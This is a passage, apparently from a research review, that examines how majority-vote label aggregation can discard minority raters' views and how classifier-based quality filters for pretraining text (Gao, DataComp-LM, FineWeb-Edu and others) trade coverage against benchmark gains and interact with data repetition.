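Aggregation is safer when the learner makes wrong assumptions, such as treating raters of very different skill as equally reliable. In that case, with a fixed number of items, the error from raw labels stops shrinking as the number of raters *m* grows, while the error from majority labels keeps falling in proportion to 1/√*m*. Aggregation also does little harm when the labels are so noisy that most are nearly a coin toss. The advantage of aggregation doesn't contradict Blackwell, because an ideal learner with the raw labels could compute the majority itself.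 Cheng and colleagues show that a learner can also estimate each rater's reliability and then use all the labels. If those estimates become accurate as the data grow, the faster rate returns.

They tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels for each photograph. Using all the labels gave better classifications and more accurate confidence than using majority labels. On a set of 10,000 everyday images with about 50 labels each, the two methods hardly differed, because the raters had been unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Using all the labels was better again when the researchers kept only the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, which an agreement filter would have removed.

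In this theory, raters disagree only because they make mistakes, which are more common on difficult items. Raw labels are worth keeping even then, but the theory doesn't cover cases where raters apply different rules.

### Raters who are usually outvoted

People seem to apply different rules when they judge hate speech, emotion or safety. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement scores (kappa) of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with emotions, and 0.46 for the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

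*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested whether a model can learn from disagreement among raters. It used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each judged for hate speech by about three of 18 raters. One model learned from the majority labels. Another shared most of its network across raters but had a separate output for each one, and took the majority of its own predictions only at the end.

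The researchers scored both models on how well they predicted the majority label, using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses hateful posts or raises false alarms. The model with separate outputs scored 59.5, and the one trained on majority labels scored 57.3. Davani and colleagues suggest that this is because two posts containing the same phrase may go to different raters, so that one ends up labelled hateful and the other doesn't. Majority labels can then look erratic even when each rater is consistent, and a model that predicts each rater separately can learn that consistency.

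The results on GoEmotions were weaker. Separate outputs did better on only two of six emotions when the data included all 82 raters, and on four after the researchers dropped raters with 1,000 labels or fewer. The differences were mostly small compared with the variation between training runs. However, the separate outputs better indicated which items people would disagree about, on the Gab posts and on nearly all the emotions.

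Later results from modeling individual raters are also mixed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites an earlier method that gave the model information about each rater and improved results on six of eight datasets. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found less benefit on HateXplain. A model trained on majority labels was right on about 80% of the posts that raters agreed on and 58% of those they disputed. A model with separate outputs for raters was less overconfident, but it was right on 83% of the agreed posts and only 54.5% of the disputed ones. Some gap in accuracy is unavoidable because any answer on a disputed post contradicts at least one rater.

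Keeping the votes doesn't guarantee that a model will represent the minority well, either. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual raters work best for raters who tend to agree with the others. Having more labels from a rater made no significant difference, so the small number of labels from some raters in GoEmotions may not fully explain its weak results.

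Keeping only the majority label can discard the judgments of many raters. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), by the same three researchers as the Gab study, measured how often each rater agreed with the majority label, using kappa to correct for chance. For "disgust" in GoEmotions, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. On a separate sentiment task, about a third of the raters, more than 450 people, also had very low agreement with the majority.

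Safety judgements show a similar problem. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which users had tried to provoke unsafe answers. Most projects use three to five raters per conversation. The researchers balanced recruitment by age and ethnicity, and also obtained a label from safety experts.

The expert label and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. A developer who kept whatever the majority called safe would keep about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe. The experts aren't necessarily right, since they also write the guidelines that define safety for such projects. But with only a majority label, a developer couldn't tell a conversation that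 almost everyone found harmless from one that 45% of the raters found unsafe.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted sets of rules that predict how each demographic group judges safety, to see which groups the majority outvotes. Most groups had rules that flagged material the majority had labelled safe. The paper suggests adding those rules to the majority's. A developer who deletes whatever the rules flag would then delete more text as more groups were included.

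Adding more raters doesn't stop majority votes from discarding minority views. Suppose one person in five holds a certain view, and a project picks its raters at random. People with that view will be the majority in about 10% of three-person panels, 6% of five-person panels and almost no hundred-person panels. A larger panel therefore removes sincere minority views as thoroughly as careless mistakes. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of work on data labelling, goes further and describes majority voting as a main source of demographic discrimination in datasets. That conclusion is most convincing for questions such as offensiveness, where there may be no single correct answer.

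### Telling carelessness from conviction

Some disagreement is just error. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a dataset of product labels for online shops, where most questions have a factual answer. An audit of 100 items with unanimous labels found no errors, though that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. All the remaining errors appeared to be among items with mixed labels. For this kind of task, agreement is a good sign that a label is correct. But deleting every disputed item would leave a model with few examples of the products that are hardest to label.

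Carelessness is also common enough to matter. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, about 15%, for poor work. They looked for people who had given every conversation the same label or had worked suspiciously fast. To check speed, they calculated how often each rater had taken less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time per conversation, which was 120 seconds.

A rater's speed is useful evidence of carelessness because it doesn't depend on whether they agreed with other raters. Identical answers are harder to interpret, because a rater who calls all 350 conversations safe may be clicking without reading or may be unusually permissive.

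Removing the raters who agree least with the majority is even riskier. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, a study of sexism detection, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) warn that discarding supposedly unreliable raters can silence rare but equally valid opinions. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites earlier research on offensive language in which low agreement was not necessarily due to poor work.

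Suppose Ana and Ben each disagree with the majority on 30 of 100 posts. Ana is careless and gives the opposite of the majority's answer at random, 30% of the time. Ben disagrees on the 30 posts written in his own dialect, because he reads certain words as friendly. If the developer shows them the same posts a month later, Ana will contradict her own earlier answers on about 42 of them and Ben on none. Ben's answers to new posts can also be predicted from the dialect, while nothing about a post predicts when Ana will make a mistake.

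Researchers use both of these differences. Davani and colleagues cite work that separates stable opinions from noise by measuring how consistent raters are with themselves. The statistical model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove labels that look like noise while keeping disagreements that follow a pattern within a group. On artificial data with known right answers, it recovered those answers better than traditional aggregation did. Models trained on its output also did significantly better.

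Neither method is complete. A rater who misunderstands the instructions may make the same mistake every time and look as consistent as Ben. A model that relies on raters' recorded backgrounds could treat a sincere view as noise if the view isn't linked to any of them. Agreement also can't reveal a bias that all the raters share. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere differences from rater error, badly designed tasks and poor items needs more work. Keeping the individual votes and response times, rather than only the majority label, lets a developer redo that separation when better methods appear.

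## What do text-quality filters keep, and what do they throw away?

Nobody knows how GPT-2 would have turned out with a threshold of 30 or 3,000 karma. But *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) varied the strictness of the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, in an early and direct test of whether stricter filtering of web text can make a language model worse.

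### A filter that helped and then did harm

Gao trained a quality classifier to tell OpenWebText2, an open collection of pages that Reddit users had upvoted, from unfiltered Common Crawl. He then filtered Common Crawl at six strengths, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents. At each strength he continued until he had collected 40 gigabytes of text, so the strictest setting went through roughly nine times as much of the archive as the mildest. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, a shortage of data can't explain the differences between them.

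The models had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GPT-2's design. Gao tested them on 13 tasks, including common-sense questions, school science, reading comprehension and biomedical research, without extra training for those tasks. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy on a few tasks stayed near chance or was too erratic to show a trend, but most of the other tasks followed the same pattern. On almost every task, the strictest filter didn't produce the best model. OpenAI had filtered even more strictly for GPT-3, discarding about 98.7% of its documents.

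Gao's error bars allow for the limited number of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

His filter had no fixed cut-off. Like GPT-3's, it drew a new random threshold for every page, which let some low-scoring pages through. The classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1. The filter then draws a number τ from a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, and keeps the page if

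τ > 1 − score.

The filter therefore keeps a page with score *s* with probability 1/(2 − *s*)^α, where a higher α makes the filter stricter. (This assumes the version of the distribution that starts at 0, since one that started at 1 would keep every page.) At α = 1, Gao's mildest setting, a page has a 50% chance of being kept if it scores 0 and a 67% chance if it scores 0.5. At α = 8, his strictest, those chances fall to 0.4% and 3.9%, while a page with a perfect score is always kept. The filter never removes any kind of text completely, but it can make some kinds very rare.

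### Noise or lost coverage?

Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, specifically its regressional form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. That label doesn't fit very well, because in the model of noisy scores described earlier, ordinary independent noise reduces the gain from stricter selection but never lowers the average quality of the kept pages. The same is true with a random threshold, because a higher α always shifts the kept pages towards higher scores.

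Heavy-tailed errors could make accuracy rise and then fall as filtering gets stricter. But if every task depended on the same general quality, we would expect accuracy to start falling at about the same filtering strength on all of them. Gao found that the best filtering strength differed from task to task, and that accuracy dropped much more suddenly on the biomedical questions than on others.

He also offers a more specific and more convincing explanation. A classifier that looks for the kind of page Reddit users link to will discard other kinds of text, however good they are. To test this, Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from OpenWebText pages and used it to measure how book-like each filtered dataset was. If the filter were selecting for quality, stricter filtering should have made the data more book-like, since junk pages look nothing like books. Instead, the book-like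 share stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. When Gao repeated the test with abstracts of biomedical papers, their share began to fall even earlier.

As the filter discarded more data, book-like and biomedical text both began to decline before accuracy fell on the corresponding tasks. Gao chose books because they resemble the passages in LAMBADA, one of his 13 tasks, which asks a model to predict a missing word. Book-like text began to decline when the filter was discarding about 20 percentage points less of the data than when LAMBADA accuracy fell. The gap was smaller for biomedical text.

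This is good evidence of lost coverage, but it has a weakness. The second classifier distinguishes books from OpenWebText, and the filter selects pages that resemble nearly the same collection as OpenWebText. If ordinary news stories replaced spam that the second classifier could not clearly classify, average book-likeness would fall even if the filter removed no book-like pages. Gao did not count how many book-like pages survived from a fixed sample of the archive, which would have shown whether the filter removed them. Gao also did not add books or biomedical abstracts back to the strictly filtered data to see whether accuracy recovered.

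All six of his settings also involve some filtering, so they don't show whether the strictest filter was worse than a random sample or had only lost some of its earlier advantage. As we saw, only a result worse than a random sample would rule out independent errors.

### Whose writing gets a high score

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) looked at the people who write the text, rather than at kinds of text as Gao did. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, they rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and upvoted web pages as the reference set and Common Crawl as the contrast. On text it hadn't seen, the replica told the reference text from Common Crawl 92% of the time.

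They then scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. These articles are useful because they all come from the same sort of publication, and we can use each school's location to learn something about the area where its writers live.

An article's subject made a large difference to its quality score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored on average 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, after allowing for length and pronouns. Articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

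Scores were also higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Individually, these effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely urban county would score about 7 points higher than one in an entirely rural county, and doubling local home values added only 1 point. Together, the demographic factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

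A strict filter can turn modest differences in score into larger differences in the chance of being kept. Under the random threshold at Gao's strictest setting, articles with scores of 0.40, 0.47 and 0.75 have about a 2.3%, 3.3% and 17% chance of being kept. The second article scores 7 points higher than the first, the same gap as between rural and urban schools, and is about 1.4 times as likely to be kept. The third scores 35 points higher than the first, the same gap as between food and the election, and is about 7 times as likely to be kept.

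Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's score with other ways of judging text and found little agreement. Scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from news sources with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from sources with a poor one. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question predicted the score far better. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Poetry and drama that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than fan fiction.

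These comparisons show that the score doesn't measure accuracy, exam performance or literary merit, though OpenAI didn't choose it to measure any of those. A false news story may teach a model as much grammar and vocabulary as a true one. Gururangan and colleagues didn't train models on the filtered text, so they say they can't draw conclusions about how the filter's preferences affect a model's behaviour. Student newspapers are also an unusual kind of writing. Still, their results establish that a developer who relies on this score is making choices about subject, style and region, probably without intending to.

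### Why the kept pages don't match the reference set

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford, shows why the pages a quality classifier picks out are not quite the ones most like its reference set.

Suppose the classifier is as accurate as it could possibly be, and learns from equal numbers of reference pages and pool pages. Its score for a page *x* is then

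score(*x*) = p_ref(*x*) / [p_ref(*x*) + p_pool(*x*)],

where p_ref(*x*) is the probability of drawing that page from the reference set and p_pool(*x*) is the probability of drawing it from the pool. Dividing the top and bottom by p_pool(*x*) shows that the score depends only on the likelihood ratio

r(*x*) = p_ref(*x*) / p_pool(*x*).

A page can therefore get a high score because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the pool.

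The table below is an invented example with four kinds of page. The last three columns show the make-up of the filtered data when a developer keeps the top 50%, 20% or 1% of the pool.

| Kind of page | Reference set | Pool | Ratio | Top 50% | Top 20% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked exercises | 10% | 1% | 10 | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Explanations | 60% | 19% | 3.2 | 38% | 95% | 0% |
| Chat | 30% | 30% | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
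| Spam | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keeping half the pool removes only the spam, which brings the data closer to the reference set. Keeping a fifth also removes the chat, although chat makes up 30% of the reference set. Keeping 1% leaves only exercises, because they have the highest ratio.

The Apple study expresses this as a reweighting of the reference set. If τ is now the lowest ratio that the filter accepts, the kept data have the distribution

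p_kept(*x*) = w(*x*) × p_ref(*x*),

where w(*x*) is proportional to 1/r(*x*) if r(*x*) is at least τ, and is 0 otherwise. In the table's 20% column, exercises have a weight proportional to 1/10 and explanations to 1/3.2. Multiplying by their shares of the reference set gives 1 to 19, or 5% and 95%. The filter has in effect discarded part of its own reference set.

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. If a model learned its training data perfectly, its loss on the reference set would be a constant plus a measure of how much the training data differ from that set. The loss should therefore fall while the filter removes spam and rise once it starts removing the kinds of text that the reference set contains.

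The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on data filtered with five different reference sets, leaving enough text that no model trained on the same text twice. For four of the five, the loss on the reference set followed this U-shaped curve, often with its lowest point at a fairly mild setting. For two of those four, OpenOrca (a collection of questions and detailed answers) and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. For the fifth, ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that the researchers also used as a test, the loss kept falling as the filter got stricter.

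They then divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top tenth fell steadily while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The U-shaped curve is the average of these opposite trends.

### Better exam results from a questionable score

The models got worse at predicting the reference sets but mostly got better at answering questions. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the researchers kept a smaller share of the pool. The main exception occurred when the reference set was mathematical web pages. Accuracy then dropped at the strictest settings, probably because the kept pages were too specialised.

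*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* attributes this to the contents of the top tenth of the reference set. Pages that score well are unlike most web pages, so they contain less of the web's noise, and they also happen to resemble exam questions. Further training a larger model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its performance on ARC-Easy, while training it on the same amount of text from the whole set did not.

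A comparison with importance sampling, which tries to reproduce the reference set's mix of text, supports this explanation. When the reference set was OpenOrca, the models it produced predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did, but answered exam questions less well. When the reference set was ARC-Easy, importance sampling did better on both counts. So copying the reference set exactly works well if the set is exactly what the developer wants, which is usually not true of a collection the developer merely considers good.

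The researchers also claim that filtered data can be better than unlimited reference data. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool as a new, very large reference set, then trained a second classifier on that set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the large reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the second selection reached 53.8%. But the "reference data" were themselves the output of a fairly mild filter, so the experiment shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped, not that filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection that people had carefully written or checked.

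The most direct test of whether the score measures quality used scrambled text. The study proposes that one dataset is cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second. This may happen because noisy text slows training so much that a model learns more about the noisy text from clean text. An ideal learner with plenty of data would never gain by training on the wrong dataset, but real training is imperfect.

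To examine this where differences in quality were clear, the researchers shuffled the words in a different share of documents in each collection. Models trained on a less scrambled collection generally did better on a more scrambled one than models trained on the more scrambled collection. The exception was the model trained on unscrambled text, presumably because it had never seen a shuffled document.

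The researchers then replaced the scrambling with classifier scores based on OpenOrca, and the orderly pattern disappeared. When they divided the pool into separate bands by score, bands from the middle were cleaner, in the study's sense, than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. This means a model could learn to predict the highest-scoring pages better from mid-scoring pages than from the highest-scoring pages themselves. The study suggests that the mid-scoring pages may simply be more varied.

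This is a demanding test, and a filter that fails it can still be useful, just as chemistry books help a student prepare for a chemistry exam even if they don't help with poetry. But the score of a filter that fails isn't a scale from bad text to good. According to the study, these classifiers bring the data closer to the benchmarks, and they are useful mainly for removing bad pages rather than for finding a small set of excellent ones.

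A filter's score can depend on accidental features of its training examples, such as their length. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than the pool's, and the classifier learned to give short pages higher scores. It still did so after the researchers removed the long documents from OpenOrca, and stopped only when they also made the pool's examples shorter. The replica of GPT-3's classifier, trained on books and encyclopedia articles, gave higher scores to long articles, so lengthening a page would raise its score under one filter and lower it under the other.

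### Two filters with large gains

Some of the best public datasets depend on quality scores, even though these scores appear unreliable. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest for data filters in which everyone draws on the same pool of web text and trains with the same recipe, so that differences in the results come from the data. The main score averages results on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

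In tests by Li and colleagues using models of 1.4 billion parameters, a dataset cleaned by hand-written rules and duplicate removal scored 27.5. Adding their best classifier, a simple model that looks at words and short phrases, raised the score to 30.2. A filter that asked a language model whether each page would be helpful reached 28.6. Some other filters lowered the score. Keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how much other pages link to them, reduced it to 26.1. Links are a kind of approval from other website owners, so filtering for approval was worse here than adding no filter. Li and colleagues also report that human judgements of quality had only limited value in identifying good training data.

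They then tried different reference sets and thresholds with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The broader score in the last column covers 53 tasks.

| Reference set | Share kept | Main score | Broader score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 |
| Instructions and explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 |
| Instructions and explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 |
| Mix similar to GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 |
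| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 |

The winning reference set combined a collection of instructions and answers with high-scoring posts from a Reddit community where people explain things in simple terms. Approval was therefore useful here, but only for picking examples within a community whose purpose already suited the tests. OpenWebText2, which relies on votes from across Reddit, did worst.

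Keeping a smaller share of the data improved the main score, but the broader score was nearly the same at 10% and 15%. Li and colleagues didn't have the computing power to study how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. They also note that models trained on their final dataset are weaker at code and mathematics.

The second dataset is FineWeb-Edu. Its developers had a language model, Llama 3, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They asked it to concentrate on school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those ratings and used it to score everything else. By keeping only pages rated 3 or higher, they reduced 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion, or about 9%. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that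 a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion.

The developers compared models trained on filtered text with models trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on the ARC science questions.

The filtered data contained more about education, history and culture, and less about business, law, entertainment, travel and property. The model trained on it was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. The model trained on unfiltered text was better at predicting general web pages, Reddit discussions and tweets in African American English. We would expect this pattern if filtering had reduced the data's coverage, and it appeared alongside an 11-point gain on a science exam.

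*The FineWeb Datasets* also includes a rare test in which the developers trained a model on text they had discarded. They had been removing duplicates from 96 crawls of the web, starting with the newest and deleting from each older crawl anything that a newer one contained. Only about a tenth of the text in a 2013 crawl survived. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the deleted text, and the surviving pages contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages presumably tend to stay online for years, so the newer crawls already had them. The developers switched to removing duplicates within each crawl separately, and results improved.

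### Why the results differ

Gao saw a decline where others saw gains, but filter strictness doesn't explain the difference. Gao kept 7% of documents at the strictest setting, while Li and colleagues kept 10% and the FineWeb developers kept about 9% of their text. The Apple researchers got good results keeping as little as 1%.

The choice of reference set explains more. Gao's classifier looked for pages like those in OpenWebText2. In the contest, filtering with that reference set scored 6.3 points lower than filtering with instructions and explanations at the same threshold. Li and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on RefinedWeb, a public dataset whose makers used rules and removed duplicates but didn't use a quality classifier. It scored 36.9, compared with 34.7 for the OpenWebText2 filter. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a strict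 filter for pages like those in OpenWebText2 may be worse than no quality classifier at all, which Gao's six settings couldn't test.

A filter's effect also depends on the data it starts with. Gao filtered raw Common Crawl, where even a crude classifier can help at first by removing obvious junk. Li and colleagues and the FineWeb developers had already removed much of the junk by other means, so their gains must come largely from choosing among reasonably clean pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that such gains may shrink as developers get more computing power.

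The choice of tests probably matters most. The Apple study relied mainly on ARC-Easy, and the largest reported gains for FineWeb-Edu were on exams. A filter that prefers explanations and textbooks has an advantage on such tests. Gao's 13 tasks also included predicting words in book-like passages and answering questions about biomedical research, and the Reddit-based filter discarded the text most relevant to them. The FineWeb developers set their threshold at 3 because it gave the best compromise between knowledge exams and other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

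## Does filtering still pay when computing power is plentiful?

A strict filter can hurt a model by leaving a worse mix of text or by leaving too little text. Gao measured only the effect of the mix, because he made up for stricter filtering by filtering more of the archive. A developer who has already used the whole archive can't replace the text that a stricter filter removes this way.

Suppose a pool contains 100 billion tokens and a filter keeps the best tenth. A developer with only enough compute to train on 10 billion tokens can filter without reducing the amount of training data. A developer with enough compute for 400 billion has to choose between training on the filtered set 40 times and training on the whole pool 4 times. The right choice depends on how quickly a good page loses its value as the model trains on it repeatedly.

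Developers of the largest models already face this choice. DCLM-Baseline, the filtered dataset from the DataComp-LM contest, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need more than five passes through the dataset.

### How quickly good data wears out

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this trade-off in models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps roughly the 10% of pairs whose captions best fit their images. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. The advantage shrank with further training, and after about 450 million examples the model trained on unfiltered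 pairs was ahead. By then, the model trained on filtered pairs had gone through each one about 35 times.

To explain the reversal, Goyal and colleagues assume that a model's error after *n* examples is

*a* × *n*^*b* + *d*,

where *b* is negative and a larger negative value means more useful data. Repetition weakens *b*. When the model sees an example for the (*k* + 1)th time, *b* has shrunk to

*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ),

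where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Suppose good pairs start with a *b* of −0.08, ordinary pairs start at −0.03, and τ is 2. On the fourth viewing, a good pair's *b* is about −0.028, so a new ordinary pair is now worth slightly more.

This is a reason to loosen the filter as computing power grows, but not necessarily to remove it. When Goyal and colleagues varied the threshold of a similar filter, keeping the top 10–20% was best for the shortest training runs and keeping 40% was best for the longest. They also warn that the reversal may come later in bigger pools, because their models learn by comparing pairs with one another, and ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) found that, for the same kind of model, filtered data alone was best for short training, but a mix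 of all the data and the filtered data was best overall.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that language models can still benefit from good data after a fair amount of repetition. They compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, the top 10% of RefinedWeb documents according to a quality classifier, with one pass over a RefinedWeb set ten times as large. Repeating the filtered data gave better results at every computing budget they tried, provided they increased the weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes it harder to memorise individual pages.

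The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. On the contest's main score, ten passes over the same text gave 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with double that amount. A single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text gave 55.0, which was still 2.7 points higher than repetition with doubled weight decay.

Fang and colleagues also tried repeating some documents more than others. In one test, a rule that gave better-scoring documents more copies, up to five, scored 41.2, while two rules that simply took the top-scoring documents scored 40.4. The difference is small, but the method lets a developer choose how often to repeat a document instead of only keeping or discarding it.

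These results depend on the fixed training budget. Fang and colleagues expect that if data were much scarcer than computing power, training for a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would beat training for very many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

Two more recent studies separate the effects of quality and quantity. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that higher-scoring text gave a lower loss when the sets compared were the same size and repeated equally often. But when the top 1% of text came to only 26 million tokens, relaxing the filter worked better than repeating that text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models that use about 80 million parameters for each token. A larger share of filtered text gave better results at any given number of repeats, but one pass over unfiltered Common Crawl beat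 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline. Jha, Li and colleagues think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both.

How many times data can be repeated without harm also depends on the model's design and the kind of text. Jha and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have recently become the dominant design. Repetition began to harm their small conventional models slightly at about 8 passes, but it began to harm mixture-of-experts models that needed the same computing power to run at 4. By 32 passes, the mixture-of-experts models had lost their usual advantage, although strong regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) could restore it. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that some domains tolerate repetition much better than others.

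### What happens without any filter

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a May 2026 study by Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University, tests the extreme case. Its title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simpler methods that make better use of growing computing power eventually outperform those built on human expertise.

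The researchers took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the contest's Common Crawl pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared datasets by the lowest loss that any model trained on each one reached, regardless of the model's size or how long it was trained. A small dataset could therefore make up for its size through repetition.

On the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The token counts in the last column are calculated from the shares they reported.

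| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Contains at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Doesn't repeat itself too much | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Looks like English to a classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb: all three rules above and some similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb plus duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

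The 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool showed no sign of catching up with the models trained on data from the four milder filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually outperformed those trained on data from any of the five filters, and larger models did so earlier in training. The best model overall had a billion parameters and was trained on the unfiltered pool.

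The first comparison used only 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, which is very little text for a large model and might make the comparison look unfair. The researchers therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and the unfiltered pool still did better.

The result for the English filter is perhaps the most surprising, because the researchers measured loss only on English text. Either the classifier had thrown away useful English or the model had learned something from the other 72% of the tokens, and the experiment doesn't show which.

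### Why large models can tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues then added junk to the data. In one test, they filled documents with 10,000 invented "words", each a random string of three to eight letters. In another, they took web pages that weren't in the pool and shuffled the words on each page. In the most extreme version, there was eight times as much shuffled text as original data, so only about one document in nine was intact.

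Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model. But at 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages eventually did better than the model trained on the pool alone. The exception was the most extreme version, which was still improving when the experiment stopped. The random strings mostly hurt slightly, and less so as the models grew. Adding a small amount of them helped, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

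The benefit of shuffled pages makes sense if we think of them as damaged new data. A page that says Paris is the capital of France still contains "Paris", "capital" and "France" after shuffling, so a model can learn that these words are related. The random strings contain no information of this kind. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can benefit from some very bad text, but not that every kind of junk is useful.

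Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose the data come from several tasks, each with its own recognisable kind of input, and the learner is a matrix that turns inputs into predictions. The matrix's rank, *r*, limits how many independent patterns it can store. The lowest possible average squared error is then

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + unavoidable noise,

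where the σ² terms measure how much each pattern contributes to the data, from largest to smallest. The learner stores the *r* largest patterns and pays for the rest.

For example, suppose 90% of the data is junk with one pattern and 10% is useful text with an unrelated pattern of the same strength. The σ² values are then 0.9 and 0.1. A rank-1 learner does best by storing the junk pattern, so it learns nothing about the useful text unless the junk is filtered out. A rank-2 learner stores both patterns, so the junk does it no harm and filtering wouldn't help it.

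In this respect, the larger learner resembles the ideal one in Blackwell's theorem. But the mathematical model assumes unlimited data and inputs that the learner can tell apart perfectly. Real networks are far more complicated, so the model shows only that the explanation is possible.

### When bad text should still do harm

If a large model copes with junk by recognising it, junk it can't recognise should still harm its training. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn it as fact. The sentence looks like a true one, so the model has no basis for treating it differently.

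They argue that such errors are fairly rare in Common Crawl. To check, they took questions from four subjects in the MMLU exam collection, searched for pages with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each page supported the right answer. On astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. On world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0. They call this a very brief study, and they chose subjects with rare keywords. The balance might be worse for subjects such as diets or elections, where more people have a reason to mislead.

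A second calculation in the paper shows when a filter would help with false statements. Let *p* be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, *c* the share of correct text that the filter keeps, and *w* the share of wrong text that it keeps. In a simplified model that answers according to the text most similar to the question, the probability of a right answer after filtering is

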